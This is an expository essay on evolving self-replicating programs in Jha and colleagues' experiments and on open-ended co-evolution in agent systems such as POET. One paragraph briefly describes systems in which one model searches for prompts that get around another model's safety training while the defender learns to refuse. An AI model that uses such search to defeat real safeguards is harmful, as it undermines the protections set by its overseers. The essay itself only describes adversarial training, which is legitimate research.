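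A broader test used a version of STEAL that was easier to evolve, and varied both the amount stolen and the share lost. Thieves averaged 17% to 21% of the population at every level of loss. Their share was 31% when STEAL took 16 units, 8% when it took 24, and 30% when it took 64. These results don't refute the calculation, because a program that steals only once per copy may avoid starvation, but starvation clearly can't explain the whole pattern.

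A simplified model suggests that the timing of selection also matters. Thieves take over if reproduction depends on the agents' energy after they interact, while non-thieves take over if it depends on their energy beforehand. When the agents could also inherit the timing rule, non-thieves took over as long as mutual theft didn't increase the total energy. Jha and colleagues conclude that the loss of energy isn't enough by itself to keep stealing rare, and that stealing stays rare because the way programs reproduce can evolve too.

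They also report that programs became more complex when they interacted only with neighbours. However, their measure of complexity can be high even when a population has stopped producing anything new. It is the entropy of the population's individual bytes minus the population's compressed size per byte, so it is high when the same sequences recur. If every program were a copy of one meaningless string of 32 different bytes, the entropy would be 5 bits per byte and the compressed size almost zero, so the population would score nearly 5. Populations on the grid did consist of more similar programs, which could account for part of their higher score.

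In a further experiment, programs received free energy only when their reserves were low, and could earn more by solving sums. They solved more sums when free energy was scarcer. In one version, a program could add a private constant to its input or, at greater risk, add its input to its partner's. Most came to favour the shared task, but they succeeded far less often when they had to find their own way of communicating the partner's number.

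Scarcity therefore forced programs to acquire a skill. But the form of the sums never changed, so a lineage that had evolved code for addition could keep using it. Competition from other programs might still have forced the lineage to change, but the experiments mostly compare populations after they have settled. They show that adaptation can begin from random code, but not that it must continue.

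### Who pays for the computation

Jha and colleagues also varied the boundary between the agent and its environment. In the main experiments, the program whose processor ran an instruction paid for it. In the alternative, payment came from the half of the loop that the instruction accessed, regardless of which processor ran it. They first disabled STEAL to isolate the effect.

When processors supplied the energy for computation, the programs that evolved were self-contained. When memory supplied it, some programs came to depend on each other. One program's processor would move into its partner's half and run instructions there that wrote back onto its own half, so the copying used the partner's energy. This arrangement was rarely stable except on the grid, where programs kept interacting with the same neighbours.

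The researchers then placed small numbers of the evolved programs among random ones. Programs that had evolved when processors were advantageous took over in every test environment. Those that had evolved when memory was advantageous took over only if they came from a grid or from conditions with very little energy. Otherwise they broke down into two-byte programs that scrambled the loop.

Another experiment added an instruction for giving energy away. The program with more energy always ran first, and a program received no more free energy once it held 128 units. When STEAL took a fixed 16 units, stealing spread through much of the population if the energy used came from processors, while sharing dominated if it came from memory. The rarity of stealing in the main experiments therefore depends on several details of the environment.

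The researchers changed which energy store an instruction drains, and different replicators evolved as a result. This changed the environment's laws, whereas redrawing the agent's boundary changes only how the system is described.

### Designed systems in which tasks and agents change together

Designers can also build the changes in directly. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which two or more parts adapt and each keeps altering the pressure on the others. It distinguishes between agents that adapt to each other, agents and environments that change together, and systems that also revise how they change.

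POET is an early example of agents and environments changing together. It pairs each agent with a simulated terrain, alters the terrains in small steps and sometimes moves agents between them. Agents eventually cross terrains that direct training can't prepare them for. But Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stop producing novelty once its agents can cross every terrain its settings allow. They expect the same of AdA, and conclude that sustaining novelty for longer would need both a richer environment and a more capable agent.

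Many newer systems generate tasks for agents built on language models. According to Zong and colleagues, some match the difficulty to the agent's success rate, and others turn its failures into new tasks. This gives the agent a steady supply of things to learn, but it doesn't necessarily penalise an agent that stops learning. Suppose the generator adjusts difficulty to keep the agent's success rate at 50%. If the agent stops improving, the tasks stop getting harder, so it succeeds as often as an agent that keeps improving.

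An opponent puts more pressure on an agent to adapt. The survey describes systems in which one model looks for prompts that get around another model's safety training, while the other learns to refuse them. If the defender stops learning, the attacker can keep finding weaknesses, so the defender has to keep adapting as long as any remain.

An agent doesn't always need to keep adapting, even against an opponent that never stops learning. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each option at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. Adapting could help the player win more against an opponent with a bad strategy, but it isn't needed to break even. In a more complicated game, a safe strategy may be too large for the agent to store or too hard to find, in which case the agent has to keep adapting.

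Zong and colleagues set two conditions for open-endedness in systems that revise their own method of changing. The method must keep changing, and the system's capacity to adapt must grow without limit. A system that alternated between two learning rates would meet the first condition. A system that runs entirely on a computer with fixed memory cannot meet the second, because it has only finitely many configurations and so its capacity to adapt has a maximum. To keep increasing that capacity, the system would have to keep acquiring hardware from the outside world.
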